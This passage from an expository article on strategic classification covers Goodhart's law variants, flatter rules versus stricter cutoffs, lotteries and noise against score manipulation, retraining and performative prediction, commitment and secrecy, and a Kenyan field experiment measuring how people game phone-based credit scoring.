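Knowing the average cost isn't enough if people differ in ways the evaluator can't see, because unequal gaming ability makes the data less informative. Hennessy and Goodhart acknowledge that such differences prevent the evaluator in Frankel and Kartik's model from eliminating the bias. Their algorithm could still find the best rule in a chosen class if the evaluator knew how costs varied across the population, but some error would remain.

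*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) finds the same limit in decisions about whom to treat. A public agency wants to offer a credit-building programme only to people who would benefit from it, but applicants can raise their predicted benefit by altering their records. As in strategic classification, a higher cutoff solves the problem if everyone can raise their predicted benefit by the same amount.

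Suppose instead that one group can raise its predicted benefit by 0.90 and another by only 0.35. A cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but it also excludes people in the second group whose true benefit is between 0 and 0.55. Any lower cutoff would admit some people in the first group whom the programme would harm.

### Goodhart's law without a manipulator

A measure can also fail when nobody manipulates it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its connection to the real goal.

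- **Regressional:** choosing high values of an imperfect measure also selects for errors in its favour. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, somebody who measures 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average on the goal.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed for which it was designed.
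- **Causal:** the decision-maker's own action changes the relationship. Somebody who builds many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind there.
- **Adversarial:** other people with different goals respond to the measure. In a story about colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, ask how much harm comes from selecting on a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the law is "benign". As the cutoff for selection rises, the correlation between the measure and the goal among those selected falls to zero, but the average value of the goal keeps rising. If the goal has variance 4, the discrepancy has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, that average approaches 80%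 of the cutoff.

The law is "weak" if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" if it falls to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which extreme discrepancies are far more common than extreme values of the goal, and tend to occur where the goal is low. In one version, raising the cutoff tenfold reduces the average goal to about a hundredth of its previous value. The result depends on this link between the goal and the discrepancy, and when the two are independent, large discrepancies make selection less useful but needn't reduce the average goal to its minimum.

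An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), gives rough limits on how selective an evaluator should be. When extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal are common, a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal may stop being useful for choosing among the top 14%. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the same measure would remain useful far beyond the top one in a billion. Their distribution therefore matters more to a college that admits very few applicants than to a lender that accepts most of them.

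A structural model of manipulation deals with the adversarial variant, and only when the evaluator knows which features people can change and how hard each one is to change. It would have predicted the cobra farms only if someone had thought to include breeding cobras as a possible response. The regression on clean data already handles the simplest form of the regressional variant, because it predicts the average outcome for people with given features and so allows for noise in those features.

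The extremal variant remains a problem. Correcting for manipulation recovers an applicant's true features, but if these are far outside the range of the earlier data, the relationship found in that data may not hold. The causal variant also remains, because Hennessy and Goodhart assume that true features predict outcomes in the same way before and after the rule takes effect. A lender that charges borrowers with low scores more interest may make them more likely to default, even if every record is accurate.

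## A flatter rule or a stricter cutoff

Economists and computer scientists give evaluators three recommendations that seem to conflict because each solves a different problem. Frankel and Kartik recommend giving a manipulable feature less weight than the data would justify. Hardt and colleagues recommend keeping a sharp cutoff but raising it. Hennessy and Goodhart predict the manipulation and correct for it, keeping the original weights where they can.

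| | Flatter rule | Stricter cutoff | Structural correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Graded, such as a loan's size | Yes or no | Graded |
| What the evaluator minimises | Average squared error | Share of wrong decisions | Squared error, plus any penalty on the weights |
| Gaming ability | Varies, and the evaluator can't see it | The same for everyone | The same for everyone, and known |
| Still best after the fact? | No | Yes, if it makes no errors | Yes |

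The most important difference between people is how much they can raise their scores by gaming. If everyone can raise a score by one unit, a stricter cutoff is nearly the same as a structural correction. A lender that subtracts 1 from every score and approves anyone left with at least 0 has set a cutoff of 1. But when the decision is yes or no, only people who need the extra points manipulate, so the lender learns which side of the line they are on but not their exact quality.

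### When only half can manipulate

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and people qualify if their quality is above 0. Half of all people can't manipulate their score, so it equals their quality. The other half can raise their score, but they lose 1 for each unit they add. They gain 1 from approval, so they will raise their score by any amount less than one unit if that gets them approved.

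A cutoff of c, somewhere between 0 and 1, leads to two kinds of mistake. The lender rejects qualified people who can't manipulate and whose quality is below c. It also approves unqualified people who can manipulate and whose quality is above c − 1. Write Φ(q) for the share of people with quality below q. The error rate is then

½[Φ(c) − ½] + ½[Φ(1 − c) − ½]

At a cutoff of 0 or 1, this is half of 0.341, or 17.1%. At 0.5 it is 19.1%, and cutoffs outside the range from 0 to 1 do worse than the nearer endpoint. The lender therefore does best by setting the cutoff as if everyone were honest or as if everyone were a manipulator. Setting it halfway, to correct for the average manipulation, is worse than not correcting. With a graded decision and squared error, by contrast, subtracting the average manipulation always helps.

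Now suppose the lender uses a lottery. The chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of −0.5 to 1 at a score of 0.5. Raising a score by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the chance of approval and costs 0.1, so nobody gains by manipulating. Somebody with a quality of q, between 0 and 0.5, faces wrongful rejection with probability 0.5 − q. Somebody at −q has the same chance of wrongful approval. Writing φ for the normal density, the error rate is

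2∫₀^0.5 (0.5 − q)φ(q) dq = 2[0.5 × 0.1915 − (0.3989 − 0.3521)] ≈ 0.098

The lottery gets 9.8% of decisions wrong, compared with 17.1% for the best cutoff.

If everyone can manipulate, the ranking reverses. With a cutoff of 1, everyone whose quality is above 0 can pass and no one below 0 finds it worthwhile to do so, so the cutoff makes no errors. The lottery still gets 9.8% of decisions wrong.

Graded decisions follow the same pattern. In Frankel and Kartik's model with m = 1, if half the population has a gaming ability of 0 and half has an ability of 2, the standard deviation of gaming ability is 1 and the commitment weight is 0.59, as in the earlier example. If everyone had an ability of 2, the evaluator would keep the full weight of 1 and subtract 2 from every score. An evaluator that can only say yes or no makes its rule flatter by using a lottery.

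### How much randomness to use

This lottery beats every cutoff when the share of people who can manipulate is between about 29% and 71%. Outside that range, the lender needs a milder one. If 90% can manipulate, for example, the best cutoff is 1, and it gets 3.4% of decisions wrong, all of them rejections of qualified people who can't manipulate. If the lender instead lowers the cutoff to just above 0.92 and approves a random 8% of the people who score between 0 and that cutoff, the error rate falls to 3.2%. In this example, a little randomness helps whenever some people can manipulate and others can't, just as a small cut in the weight helps Frankel and Kartik's evaluator.

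Gamba and Hennesy also find that the harm comes from uneven manipulation. In their linear calculations, all borrowers who manipulate do so by the same fixed amount, but their costs of manipulating differ. As the feature becomes a stronger predictor, the extra error that remains after refitting the naive rule first rises and then falls, because a higher weight eventually leads most borrowers to manipulate.

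The steeper rule that can help such a lender therefore suits strong predictors. When the feature is a weak predictor, the lender should instead lower its weight so that few people manipulate it. If even the borrower with the highest cost manipulates, everyone manipulates by the same amount, so the structural correction works perfectly even though costs differ.

### Accuracy and wasted effort

The case for lotteries is stronger when the evaluator cares about the effort its rule causes. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort qualified people put into manipulation. They prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to manipulate if moving from one score to another takes everyone the same effort, lowering a score takes none, and one long move never takes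 more effort than several short ones.

Their proof resembles the replacement argument for insurance contracts. Starting from any rule, they calculate each person's best chance of approval minus the effort needed to get it. A new rule then offers each person that net chance for showing their true score. Nobody gains by manipulating, because moving to another score never raises the chance of approval by more than the effort it takes. Unqualified people are no more likely to be approved than before, and any drop in qualified people's chances is no larger than the effort they save.

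This changes the verdict on the population in which everyone can manipulate. The cutoff of 1 makes no errors, but qualified people with a quality between 0 and 1 have to make up the difference. Averaged over the whole population, they spend

∫₀¹ (1 − q)φ(q) dq = 0.341 − (0.399 − 0.242) ≈ 0.184

The lottery wastes no effort and loses 0.098 through errors, so it is more efficient than the cutoff. This comparison gives one wrong decision the same weight as effort worth one approval. If the evaluator gives effort less than about 53% of that weight, the cutoff is better. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem no longer holds once effort counts for less than errors.

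An evaluator that cares only about accuracy may want some people to manipulate. In the population where half can manipulate, suppose the lender sets a cutoff just above 0.5. It approves everyone at or above the cutoff and half of those who score between 0 and the cutoff. Its error rate is 9.6%, slightly lower than the first lottery's 9.8%, because qualified people who can manipulate now raise their scores and are sure of approval.

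Braverman and Garg give a more extreme example. A third of applicants are at each of levels 1, 2 and 3, and those at 2 and 3 are qualified. Moving between levels 1 and 2 is free, and reaching level 3 from either costs 0.9, where approval is worth 1. No cutoff can get more than two-thirds of decisions right, because it can't separate level 1 from level 2. A lottery that always approves level 3, never approves level 2 and approves level 1 a tenth of the time gets about 97% right. Applicants at level 2 move up to 3, while those at level 1 stay because they already have a 10% chance of approval and would gain nothing by moving. This result depends on applicants at level 2 moving up, even though they would do equally well by dropping to level 1.

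### Whether a lottery can do worse

Geary and Gouk (2025) point out in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best lottery is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, since a fixed rule is a lottery with one outcome. No lottery can improve on a fixed rule that already makes no errors, as happens when everyone can manipulate equally.

They also give conditions under which randomizing is strictly better than using the best fixed rule. The best fixed rule must make some errors, and there must be two equally good rules to which people respond differently. In their proof, the decision-maker picks one of the two at random with equal probability. They assume that people's best response to a rule is also the response that causes the most errors under it.

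That assumption can fail, because manipulation by qualified people helps the evaluator. In the population where half can manipulate, cutoffs of 0 and 1 are equally good, but choosing between them with equal probability gets 18.1% of decisions wrong, more than either cutoff alone. Qualified people with a quality below 0.5 no longer find it worthwhile to reach 1, so the lender rejects them half the time. Randomness helps here only if the lender accounts for the costs of manipulation when choosing the probabilities.

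### Objections to lotteries

A lottery can reject one applicant and approve another with the same record, or even reject a qualified applicant and approve an unqualified one. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

A cutoff can also treat people of the same quality differently, though less visibly. With a cutoff of 1, the lender in the example rejects 68% of the qualified people who can't manipulate and none of those who can. The lottery gives people of the same quality the same chance, whether or not they can manipulate. Those equal chances may not satisfy a court, which would look at the records people submit.

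When colleges compete, a single college has little reason to use a lottery for the benefit of all, just as it has little reason to flatten its rule. Applying to several colleges with lotteries can also give a student more reason to raise a score. Suppose a student applies to three colleges that each use the lottery above and draw independently. Raising a score from −0.5 to −0.4 increases the chance of admission at each college from 0 to 10%, but it increases the chance of getting into at least one from 0 to 27%. If the student wants only one place, raising the score by 0.1 is now worthwhile. To prevent this, the colleges would have to coordinate on a flatter lottery.

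Applicants must also act before they know the result of the draw. If the lender announced each person's cutoff before they acted, people would respond to that cutoff, and the lottery's error rate would be an average of the error rates of ordinary cutoffs, so it could not be lower than 17.1%. Hutton and colleagues' method requires the lender to reveal the draw, but their lender is still learning which rule to use, while Braverman and Garg's already knows the population.

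Finally, the evaluator has a reason to abandon the lottery once the records are in. Since nobody manipulates, every score is accurate, and a cutoff of 0 would make no errors. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than every fixed rule has this problem. If approving a record only some of the time is still best at that point, people with that record must be equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. The evaluator could then reject them all without losing accuracy, so it wouldn't need the lottery.

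### Putting the randomness in the data

Braverman and Garg respond by making the data noisier and letting the evaluator use an ordinary cutoff. Suppose the test adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each score, with every amount equally likely. The lender sees only the noisy score and approves anyone whose noisy score is at least 0. An applicant with a quality of 0.3 passes unless the noise is below −0.3, so the chance of approval is 80%, the same as in the lottery. Nobody gains by manipulating, and the error rate is again 9.8%.

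Applicants with the same noisy score now get the same decision. The lender has no reason to change its rule, because a cutoff of 0 is the best use of the scores it sees. As with Ball's credit scores, seeing less makes it easier for the lender to keep to its rule.

Noise can also reduce unfairness between groups. Braverman and Garg consider two groups that are equally qualified but face different manipulation costs. Assuming those costs are not extremely different, a single cutoff chosen for overall accuracy suits the larger group better, so the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody manipulates and the decisions are equally accurate for both groups. In some cases overall accuracy also improves.

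With the noise, the applicant with a quality of 0.3 still has a 20% chance of being rejected. If everyone could manipulate equally, adding noise would raise the lender's error rate from zero to 9.8%, although qualified applicants would no longer have to spend anything to pass.

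## Whether the evaluator can keep to its rule

A lender that sees only noisy scores has no reason to change its cutoff, but most lenders see the data itself. In Frankel and Kartik's example, with k = 1 and uncorrelated traits, the commitment weight is 0.59, but a regression on the resulting data has a slope of 0.74. If the lender switches to 0.74 before borrowers can react, its loss falls from 0.289 to 0.258. Once borrowers react, the loss rises to 0.370, even if the lender adjusts the constant to keep its estimates right on average.

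Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, defending them is worthwhile. People who foresee this build anyway, just as borrowers who expect the lender to raise its weight manipulate more from the start.

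### Where retraining leads

A lender can abandon its rule without meaning to, simply by retraining, which means refitting the rule to the data generated under the previous one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, point out that a standard method trained on data from the commitment rule may learn a different rule. In the example, a lender that starts at the commitment weight and keeps retraining uses these weights:

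0.59, 0.74, 0.64, 0.71, 0.67, 0.69, …

The weights alternate between higher and lower values as they approach the fixed point of 0.68, where the loss is 0.318. This happens because a high weight leads to heavy manipulation, which lowers the next regression slope. The lower weight then leads to cleaner data and a higher slope.

Retraining doesn't always settle. When agents respond to a weight of β, the regression slope is β̂(β) = 1/(1 + k²β²). Near the fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error in the weight by the derivative of this function:

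−2k²β/(1 + k²β²)² = −2k²β³ = −2(1 − β)

The two simplifications use the fixed-point equation, k²β³ + β − 1 = 0. The error shrinks only if the fixed-point weight β is above ½, which requires k to be below 2. At k = 1 the multiplier is about −0.64, so each error is roughly two-thirds the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign.

If k is above 2, the lender ends up alternating between two weights that sum to 1 and have a product of 1/k². At k = 3, the weights are 0.87 and 0.13, and the losses are 5.24 and 0.76. The average loss is three times what the lender would lose by ignoring the feature. The loss would be 0.60 at the fixed-point weight of 0.40 and 0.56 at the commitment weight of 0.33. The lender could stop the cycle by moving only halfway to the new estimate each time, but the weight would then settle at 0.40 rather than 0.33.

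Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three features. The first is the best predictor and the easiest to manipulate. A random half of the people find all manipulation ten times as hard as the other half do. The table gives each rule's average squared error, both on the data used to fit it and after people respond to it.

| Rule | Weights on the three features | Error on the fitting data | Error after people respond |
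|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Anticipates manipulation | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Under the naive rule, people with low costs raise the first feature by about 30 units, which raises their decisions by about 90. People with high costs raise theirs by only about 9. The retrained rule therefore drops the first feature and relies on the other two, which hardly anyone had manipulated. People then manipulate those two instead of the first, so the first looks like an excellent predictor again. The rule that anticipates manipulation performs much worse than the others on its fitting data but by far the best in use. Even so, it is only moderately useful, because giving everyone the same decision would produce an error of about 10.

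The large errors from retraining depend on discarding old data. In an online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) report retraining on data from all previous rounds instead of only the latest. The error fell to about 10 on the second retraining and eventually settled at 7.19, close to the 6.86 of the anticipating rule. They also simulated retraining with manipulation costs estimated from their field experiment in Kenya. Performance came close to that of the anticipating rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small when the target was income, but when the target was intelligence, the retrained rule eventually did worse than one that had never been retrained.

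### Stable rules and optimal rules

Computer scientists call these dynamics performative prediction, a term for any case in which a prediction changes the data. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that results from using it, and performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from its own use. For the lender, the stable model is the fixed-point rule and the optimal model is the commitment rule. Retraining is a way to find the stable model, which may be far from optimal.

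The 2020 paper also gave conditions under which retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates them. The loss function must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning its curvature has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. The data must also change little enough, relative to that curvature, when the model changes. For a single prediction judged by squared error, the outcome must move by less than one unit when the prediction moves by one. Without these assumptions, there is no general guarantee of convergence, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

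Decisions with a cutoff easily violate the condition. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less and, in the extreme case, students who get help always graduate and the others never do. If the school predicts 0 for everyone, everyone gets help and graduates, so it retrains and predicts 1. Then nobody gets help or graduates, so it goes back to predicting 0. This follows an example in the 2020 paper where no prediction is stable. The optimal prediction is ½ for everyone, which has a squared error of ¼, while the retrained predictions always have an error of 1.

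If the school instead predicts the average of all past outcomes, its predictions run 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and approach ½. Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result for "no-regret" methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. A random choice among the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to predictions. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when predictions strongly influence the data, even if such a model exists. But the comparison with hindsight holds the data fixed, so a stable mixture can still have a higher loss than a rule chosen for the data that rule would produce.

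Lenders also don't learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that retraining only on observed outcomes can prevent convergence to a stable model. They propose preparing for the worst case within a confidence interval for the probability of repayment, which keeps the result within a bounded distance of the stable model.

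### The case for retraining

In the worked example, the fixed-point rule's loss is only about 10% higher than the commitment rule's, and a lender can find the fixed-point rule by retraining, without knowing manipulation costs. Finding the commitment rule requires an estimate of k. If the true value is 1, a lender that commits to the weight for its estimate does better than the fixed point only if the estimate is between about 0.71 and 1.47. A lender that thought k was 2 would choose a weight of 0.42 and have a loss of 0.370, compared with 0.318 from retraining.

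Retraining also adapts to changes that nobody modelled, such as a new way to manipulate a feature. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can work even when a model strongly influences outcomes, provided that the outcomes also reflect something the model can't change. A video platform's model influences outcomes, for example, if the platform shows a video more prominently when the model predicts a longer watch time. Suppose the actual watch time equals the video's quality plus twice the prediction. For a video with a quality of 6, retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 6, 18, 42 and ever higher numbers.

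Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty divides each new estimate by 5, the predictions become 1.2, 1.68, 1.87 and so on, approaching 2. Each video's prediction settles at a third of the video's quality, so the platform ranks the videos correctly. The platform can also learn the strength of its influence from two rounds of retraining. The prediction first rises by 1.2 and then by 0.48, which is 0.4 times as much. Multiplying 0.4 by 5 gives 2, the effect of the prediction on watch time. This calculation fails in a changing environment unless the platform knows more about how quality and its influence change over time.

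The theorem requires the best new prediction to be a linear function of the current one, which isn't true of muddled data, but a penalty can still help there. If the lender in the worked example divides each new regression slope by 1.26, retraining settles at 0.59, the commitment weight. The lender can keep retraining and remain committed as long as it keeps the penalty. However, it has to know k to choose the penalty, and removing the penalty will always appear to improve accuracy on the latest data.

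### What can sustain commitment

A lender may keep its promise because breaking it would make later promises worthless. Suppose borrowers trust the lender to use its promised weight of 0.59 until they see it use another, and after that they always expect the fixed-point rule. Breaking the promise lowers the lender's loss by 0.031 for one round and raises it by 0.028 in every later round. The lender keeps its word if it values each round at least 52% as much as the round before. If borrowers take five rounds to notice the breach, this threshold rises to 88%.

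Publishing the formula helps hold a lender to it, because borrowers can notice a change sooner. Anybody who knows two people's records and decisions can calculate the weight on a single feature under the linear rules that Frankel and Kartik defend. The law can add to this pressure. Björkegren and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems. But disclosure doesn't stop a lender from changing its formula unless a regulator also has to approve the change.

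A procedure that slows rule changes can make up for an evaluator's weak promise to keep its rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic policy rules might take effect only after a two-year delay. Suppose the lender can change its weight once a year and considers raising it from 0.59 to 0.74. Its loss would be 0.258 until borrowers adapted and 0.370 for the rest of the year. The change would lower its average loss over the year only if borrowers took more than about eight and a half months to adapt. A smaller increase would still lower the loss if they adapted sooner, but the faster they adapt, the smaller the best increase becomes.

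Tijana Zrnic and colleagues argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the side that adapts more slowly is in effect the leader. A lender that retrains its model every night is a follower, whatever it has announced. But updating slowly also delays the lender's response to real changes in borrowers' behaviour, which are one of the main reasons to retrain.

An evaluator can also avoid the temptation by giving up access to the individual features and relying on a scoring intermediary.

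### Competing lenders and colleges

Competition weakens commitment even among lenders that keep their promises. Suppose several equally important lenders judge the same borrowers, who respond to the average of the lenders' weights, B. Each borrower then shows x = η + Bγ. In the worked example, the loss of a lender with weight β is

(1 − β)² + β²B²

A lender with a share s of the market knows that raising its own weight by 0.01 raises B by only 0.01s. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero, and then setting β equal to B because all the lenders are alike, gives

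(1 + s)β³ + β − 1 = 0

With one lender, s is 1 and this is the equation for the commitment weight. As s approaches 0, it becomes the equation for the fixed point.

| Number of lenders | Weight | Loss for each lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.310 |
| Very many | 0.68 | 0.318 |

Two competing lenders keep more than four-fifths of the benefit of commitment, while ten keep about a quarter. The benefit shrinks because each lender bears the full loss from using the data less accurately but shares the benefit of cleaner data with its rivals. This supports Frankel and Kartik's suggestion that admissions become less accurate as competition between colleges increases.

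The calculation leaves out borrowers' freedom to choose a lender, which makes the problem worse. A lender that uses the commitment rule underrates borrowers with above-average records, so a small rival can offer them a lower interest rate. The first lender keeps more of the borrowers with below-average records, whom its flat rule overrates. An industry-wide rule would prevent this, but an agreement among lenders to use less information could also help them hide collusion on prices.

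### Keeping the rule secret

Many organisations hide their rules instead of committing to them. Björkegren and colleagues describe secrecy combined with retraining as a common defence against manipulation. Secrecy is attractive because people can't easily game a rule they don't know, and in the Kenyan experiment publishing the rules made them less accurate.

But secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Applicants can also learn from one another, as Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues modelled in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021).

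Partial secrecy can be worse than none. Suppose all borrowers have a gaming ability of 2, and their natural actions have a standard deviation of 1. A lender that publishes its rule can correct for the manipulation exactly. If the rule is secret and only half of the borrowers discover it, the other half act as if they had no gaming ability. This creates the muddling that secrecy was supposed to prevent, and even the best linear rule has a loss of 0.289.

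Hiding the rule can also slow the evaluator's learning. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by a number between 0 and 1. If this number is 0.9 and the history is long, a new rule makes up only 10% of the applicants' estimate after one round and doesn't make up more than half until the seventh. The evaluator may have to make many mistakes before it learns how people respond to the new rule.

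Rejections also become less informative when applicants have to guess the rule. If applicants can see the rule, a rejected record is always an original one, but applicants who are guessing may alter their records and still be rejected. If ten different original records could have been changed into the same rejected record, the evaluator can't tell which one the applicant started with.

The paper proves that each of these effects can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes for evaluators that don't randomise. With a memory factor of 0.9, slow responses can multiply it by about 10, and so can ambiguity between ten original records. These results assume that some candidate rule would make no mistakes if the evaluator used it throughout. An evaluator that had already found this rule and kept using it would lose nothing by hiding it. The results also assume that applicants always act on their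 best guess, which leaves out people whom secrecy discourages from trying.

A lender that keeps its rule secret also loses the benefit of commitment. A low weight can't discourage manipulation if borrowers never see it, and the lender can return to the regression slope without their noticing. Borrowers who understand this will expect the lender to make full use of the data. If they guess its rule correctly, the outcome is the fixed point. Secrecy improves on that only to the extent that it keeps borrowers from working out what the lender rewards.

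## Whether manipulation can be measured in advance

A lender that publishes its rule has to estimate how borrowers will respond. If the estimate is too inaccurate, the lender would do better to keep retraining the rule. It can't get this estimate from data collected before the rule took effect, because nobody had a reason to manipulate anything then.

Björkegren and colleagues measured people's responses in a field experiment in Kenya. As far as they know, nobody had previously deployed a rule designed to anticipate manipulation and tested it on people who could manipulate their data. EconPapers lists the study in the ninth 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*.

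### Paying people to change how they use their phones

In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from an app that decides how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app with the Busara Center in Nairobi, and 1,557 adults installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls and texts, battery levels and which other apps people used. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people instead.

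Each Wednesday, participants could accept a challenge that lasted until the following Tuesday. There were three kinds:

- **Control challenges** paid the same amount however people used their phones. Everyone started with one of these, which revealed their natural actions.
- **Simple challenges** paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one US cent. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative, so that people lost money for each call or text.
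- **Complex challenges** offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner", or has some other characteristic. These tested complete decision rules.

In the complex challenges, some participants saw only the characteristic and the maximum reward. Others also saw the formula and could use sliders to calculate what they would earn. Björkegren and colleagues made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later received the same challenge with the formula hidden.

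### What people changed

The simple challenges changed some behaviours much more than others. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, although the standard error is 16. The number of people they called during working hours rose by only half a person for each extra cent.

The researchers estimated costs from these responses using the same quadratic form as Hennessy and Goodhart. With this form, a person of average gaming ability responds to a weight of β by shifting a behaviour by β/c, where c is the cost of that behaviour. The table shows some of the estimated costs, with the weekly change each implies for a reward of one cent per unit.

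| Behaviour | Cost, c | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 texts |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 18 texts |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 calls |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 calls |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 people |
| Average length of evening calls | 19,761 | Less than 0.001 seconds |

People can change their own calls more easily than other people's, and can send more texts more easily than they can alter a pattern. For example, varying the number of texts from one weekday to another has an estimated cost of 28.

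Estimates of low costs are more reliable than estimates of high ones. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the costs once during the experiment and again after it ended. The two estimates matched to two decimal places for the five behaviours with the lowest costs, but the estimate for the average length of evening calls rose from 19 to 19,761. At either cost, people would hardly respond to a small reward, so the difference matters little for a rule that gives this behaviour a low weight. It would matter for predicting the response to a very large reward.

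People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour. Somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as somebody at the 10th. Little of this difference was visible in advance. Of the characteristics the researchers tried, self-reported technical skill explained the most, but people with advanced skills found manipulation only 9% easier on average.

Once the researchers paid for the behaviours, those that were easier to manipulate also varied more from person to person, nearly in proportion. This fits Frankel and Kartik's model, in which a higher m increases both the average amount of manipulation and the differences between people. In Kenya, the average predicted those harmful differences well.

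### From costs to a decision rule

The estimator resembles Hennessy and Goodhart's algorithm but also allows for unequal gaming ability. It first estimates each person's natural actions from the control weeks. It then uses the random payments to estimate the cost of each behaviour, and compares people's responses with the predicted ones to estimate how much gaming ability varies.

Like that algorithm, the estimator tests each candidate rule on the data the rule would produce. Nobody knows a new applicant's gaming ability, so the estimator repeats the calculation with several random draws from the estimated distribution. It then chooses the rule that minimizes the average squared error across these simulated responses plus a Lasso penalty on the weights.

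The standard rule for comparison was an ordinary Lasso fitted to the control weeks. Both rules used at most three features, partly so that people could read them on a small phone screen. In the income challenge, each rule had a constant of about $3 and the following weights, in cents per call or text.

| Feature | Standard rule | Anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
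| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0 | −0.121 |

People with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The anticipating rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to manipulate, and cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. According to the model, the standard rule would lead a person of average gaming ability to send 11 fewer texts a week, while the anticipating rule would lead them to send about 3 fewer and reduce their evening texts by about 2.

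### The cost of transparency

Björkegren and colleagues measured a rule's accuracy by its typical error, the difference between what it paid a person and what it should have paid them. In the income challenge, the correct payment rose with income up to 1,000 shillings. The October 2025 version of the paper gives these errors in dollars, with standard errors in brackets for the rules in use. The last two columns combine eight targets, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

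| | Income, standard | Income, anticipating | All targets, standard | All targets, anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, no manipulation | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted, rule disclosed | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | 3.55 (0.25) | 3.53 (0.22) | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Actual, rule disclosed | 3.68 (0.18) | 3.48 (0.20) | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

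When the rules were disclosed, the anticipating rules' typical error was 51 cents lower across all targets, an 11% improvement (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The anticipating rules also did slightly better when hidden, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Disclosing the rule and also switching to one that anticipates manipulation would raise error by only 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Switching therefore removes about 59% of the increase in error from disclosure. The standard error of that estimate is 18.7 points, so anything from about 22% to 96% is plausible.

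The 9.3% figure comes from comparing a disclosed anticipating rule with a hidden standard rule, which is the relevant comparison for an organisation that now relies on secrecy. If an organisation already used an anticipating rule in secret, disclosing it would raise the organisation's error by about 11%.

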